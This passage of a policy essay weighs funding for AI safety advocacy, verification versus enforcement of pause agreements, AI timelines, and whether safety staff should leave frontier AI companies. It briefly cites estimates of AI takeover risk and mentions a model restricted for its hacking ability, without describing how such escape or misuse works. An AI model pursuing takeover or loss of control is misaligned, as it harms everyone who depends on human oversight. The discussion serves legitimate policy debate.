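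Election campaigns have attracted new donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that one new safety super PAC announced $4 million in spending that October and another raised $1.65 million. Leading the Future, the main opposing group, had received no donations in the previous quarter.

Street-level organizing still has very little money. PauseAI, which has groups in more than 15 countries, has received about $600,000 since 2023. Coefficient Giving's expected grants for 2026 total more than 1,600 times that amount. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she could not act without public support. With another €600,000, PauseAI would hire people to run large campaigns and deal with the press.

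A shortage of money doesn't prove that more money would help. The best evidence that it would comes from ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) compares its recruitment of British parliamentarians with eight other UK campaigns and concludes that more funding for this work is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from AI seriously. But recruiting a lawmaker is several steps short of passing a law. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) has the same limitation, since it forecasts whether ControlAI will collect 250 lawmakers' signatures.

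None of these counts separates out the engineers who build verification tools. That work could be even more neglected than lobbying.

### Should engineers go into politics?

Steinhardt argues that technically skilled people who enter politics give up their main advantage. Green-Lowe partly agrees, because he thinks the best advocates are extroverts who can quickly tell what strangers are feeling, and few researchers are like this. But he would still retrain some researchers as advocates. He compares them to a sixth surveyor on a building site, who would get more houses built by spending six months learning carpentry and six months doing it than by surveying all year.

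Samuel Buteau was a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group before he became ControlAI's only campaigner in Canada. Writing as Ishual (2026), he reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, nearly a third of the parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement on AI risk.

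Buteau's success shows that some technical people can do politics, but not how many. Researchers who tried lobbying and gave up are less likely to write about it. His background may also have helped, because lawmakers hear from many lobbyists and few AI scientists. An engineer who is curious about politics could try briefing lawmakers a few times before resigning from a technical job.

Steinhardt's argument doesn't apply to money, because a donor can pay an experienced lobbyist. American tax rules make individual donors especially useful to lobbying groups. Gifts to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't fund such groups, although they can fund research.

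### Detection or punishment first?

In the earlier example of two companies that agree to pause, cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment reaches about one-third. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.6 and the chance of punishment is 0.2, for a product of 0.12. Adding 0.1 to the chance of punishment raises the product by 0.06, while adding 0.1 to the chance of detection raises it by 0.02, so the same improvement has three times the effect on the political side as on the technical side. These figures are illustrative, and neither improvement would be enough to deter cheating.

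The result reverses if detection is weaker than punishment. With detection at 0.2 and punishment at 0.6, an increase in detection does three times as much good as an equal increase in punishment. This may be true of small, hidden clusters of chips, which satellites can't find. The result also reverses if detection is much easier to improve. In the first example, an effort that would add 0.1 to punishment does more good on detection if it can add over 0.3 there. Better tools can also make compliance less burdensome, which lowers the threshold.

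The essay from CeSIA's head cites an attempt to quantify the value of political will. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates a 45 percent risk of an AI takeover if the world carries on roughly as it is. With a strong international agreement, a slowdown and real enforcement, he puts the risk at about 19 percent. His earlier estimate for that scenario was 7 percent, so these numbers can change a lot. The agreement would also depend on verification, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to political will.

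CeSIA's head thinks basic verification is already good enough to start with, and that too few officials understand the danger. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by late 2027. But the essay counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them, and that smaller number matters more for punishment.

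Green-Lowe, Steinhardt and CeSIA's head all recommend the kind of work their own organizations do. CeSIA's head admits this and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

### How much time is there?

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI could take over its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial slowdown. Hashim and Irwin report that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark also thinks AI could become able to improve itself without human help in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil, however, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Full automation is a broader milestone than replacing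 AI researchers, so the forecasts are somewhat closer than they look. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The table shows roughly when different measures could be ready if work on them began or continued from December 2026. The figure for new chips is a rough guess.

| Measure | Basis for the estimate | Could be ready |
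|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at known sites | Existing methods, if governments agree | 2027 |
| Location checks on recent chips | About a year, by the more optimistic estimate | End of 2027 |
| Federal law that passes in early 2027 | A year to take effect, like New York's RAISE Act | Early 2028 |
| Campaign like Canada's | 16 months to win 40 public supporters | Spring 2028 |
| New state law | 19 months from the RAISE Act's passage to its start | Mid-2028 |
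| New security features in chips | Two years or more to design, then sales | 2029 or later |
| Treaty like START | 12 years from first talks to entry into force | Around 2038 |

If Erdil's median is right, all of these could be ready in time. If the AI Futures Project is right, only the first two could be, and only if governments already want them. New chip features would also take time to spread. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, a quarter of all chips would still lack it after two years.

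Elections may also come too late. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians managed to do anything about AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably have replaced the best AI researchers by then.

If advanced AI is likely to arrive soon, money is better spent supporting existing bills and persuading governments to use tools that already work. A new campaign group would spend much of the available time hiring and learning. If advanced AI is likely to take longer, there is time to develop both new campaigners and new tools.

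One good argument for starting on slow tools anyway is that political will can rise within days, but nobody can design and manufacture a new chip that quickly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and several chief executives called for a slowdown. If a worse event makes governments willing to act, they will have only the tools that engineers have already built.

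CeSIA's head replies that even a shocking event doesn't convince officials who haven't thought about the danger before. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the officials CeSIA met became more interested in cybersecurity but not in loss of control. Some asked whether it was just hype. Someone has to explain the larger danger beforehand, and one meeting is rarely enough. But the essay predates the events of September, and officials may be easier to convince now.

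### Should safety-minded staff leave frontier companies?

On October 8, Bengio (2026) published an open letter asking employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

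Bengio admitted there are good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero does alignment research, so an employee who moves there leaves the AI race but doesn't work on either public opposition or technical governance.

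Others have left for jobs closer to technical governance. Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. An evaluator who knows a company from the inside can ask better questions, though METR still needs companies' permission to see much of their data.

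The best case for staying is that employees can sometimes change what their company does. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pulled a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. That is more than 40 times what PauseAI has received since 2023. Employees can also speak publicly without resigning. Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Any agreement that relies on whistleblowers also needs people inside the companies who are willing to report violations.

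When someone resigns, the company loses only the time and money it takes to replace them. If the replacement cares less about safety, the company may become slightly faster and less careful. Later resignations will probably also get less publicity, and the twentieth open letter will get less attention than Coxon's post did. Many resignations at once could do more, because the company would struggle to replace a whole team of specialists.

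An AI company employee who can influence release decisions, or would notice if the company broke its promises, has a good reason to stay. Someone whose safety work mainly helps the company ship its next model has a much stronger case for leaving, especially if an evaluator, a regulator or a campaign has a job for them. Employees who stay can test their influence by asking for something specific, such as outside access to training plans, and deciding in advance how long they will wait for an answer.
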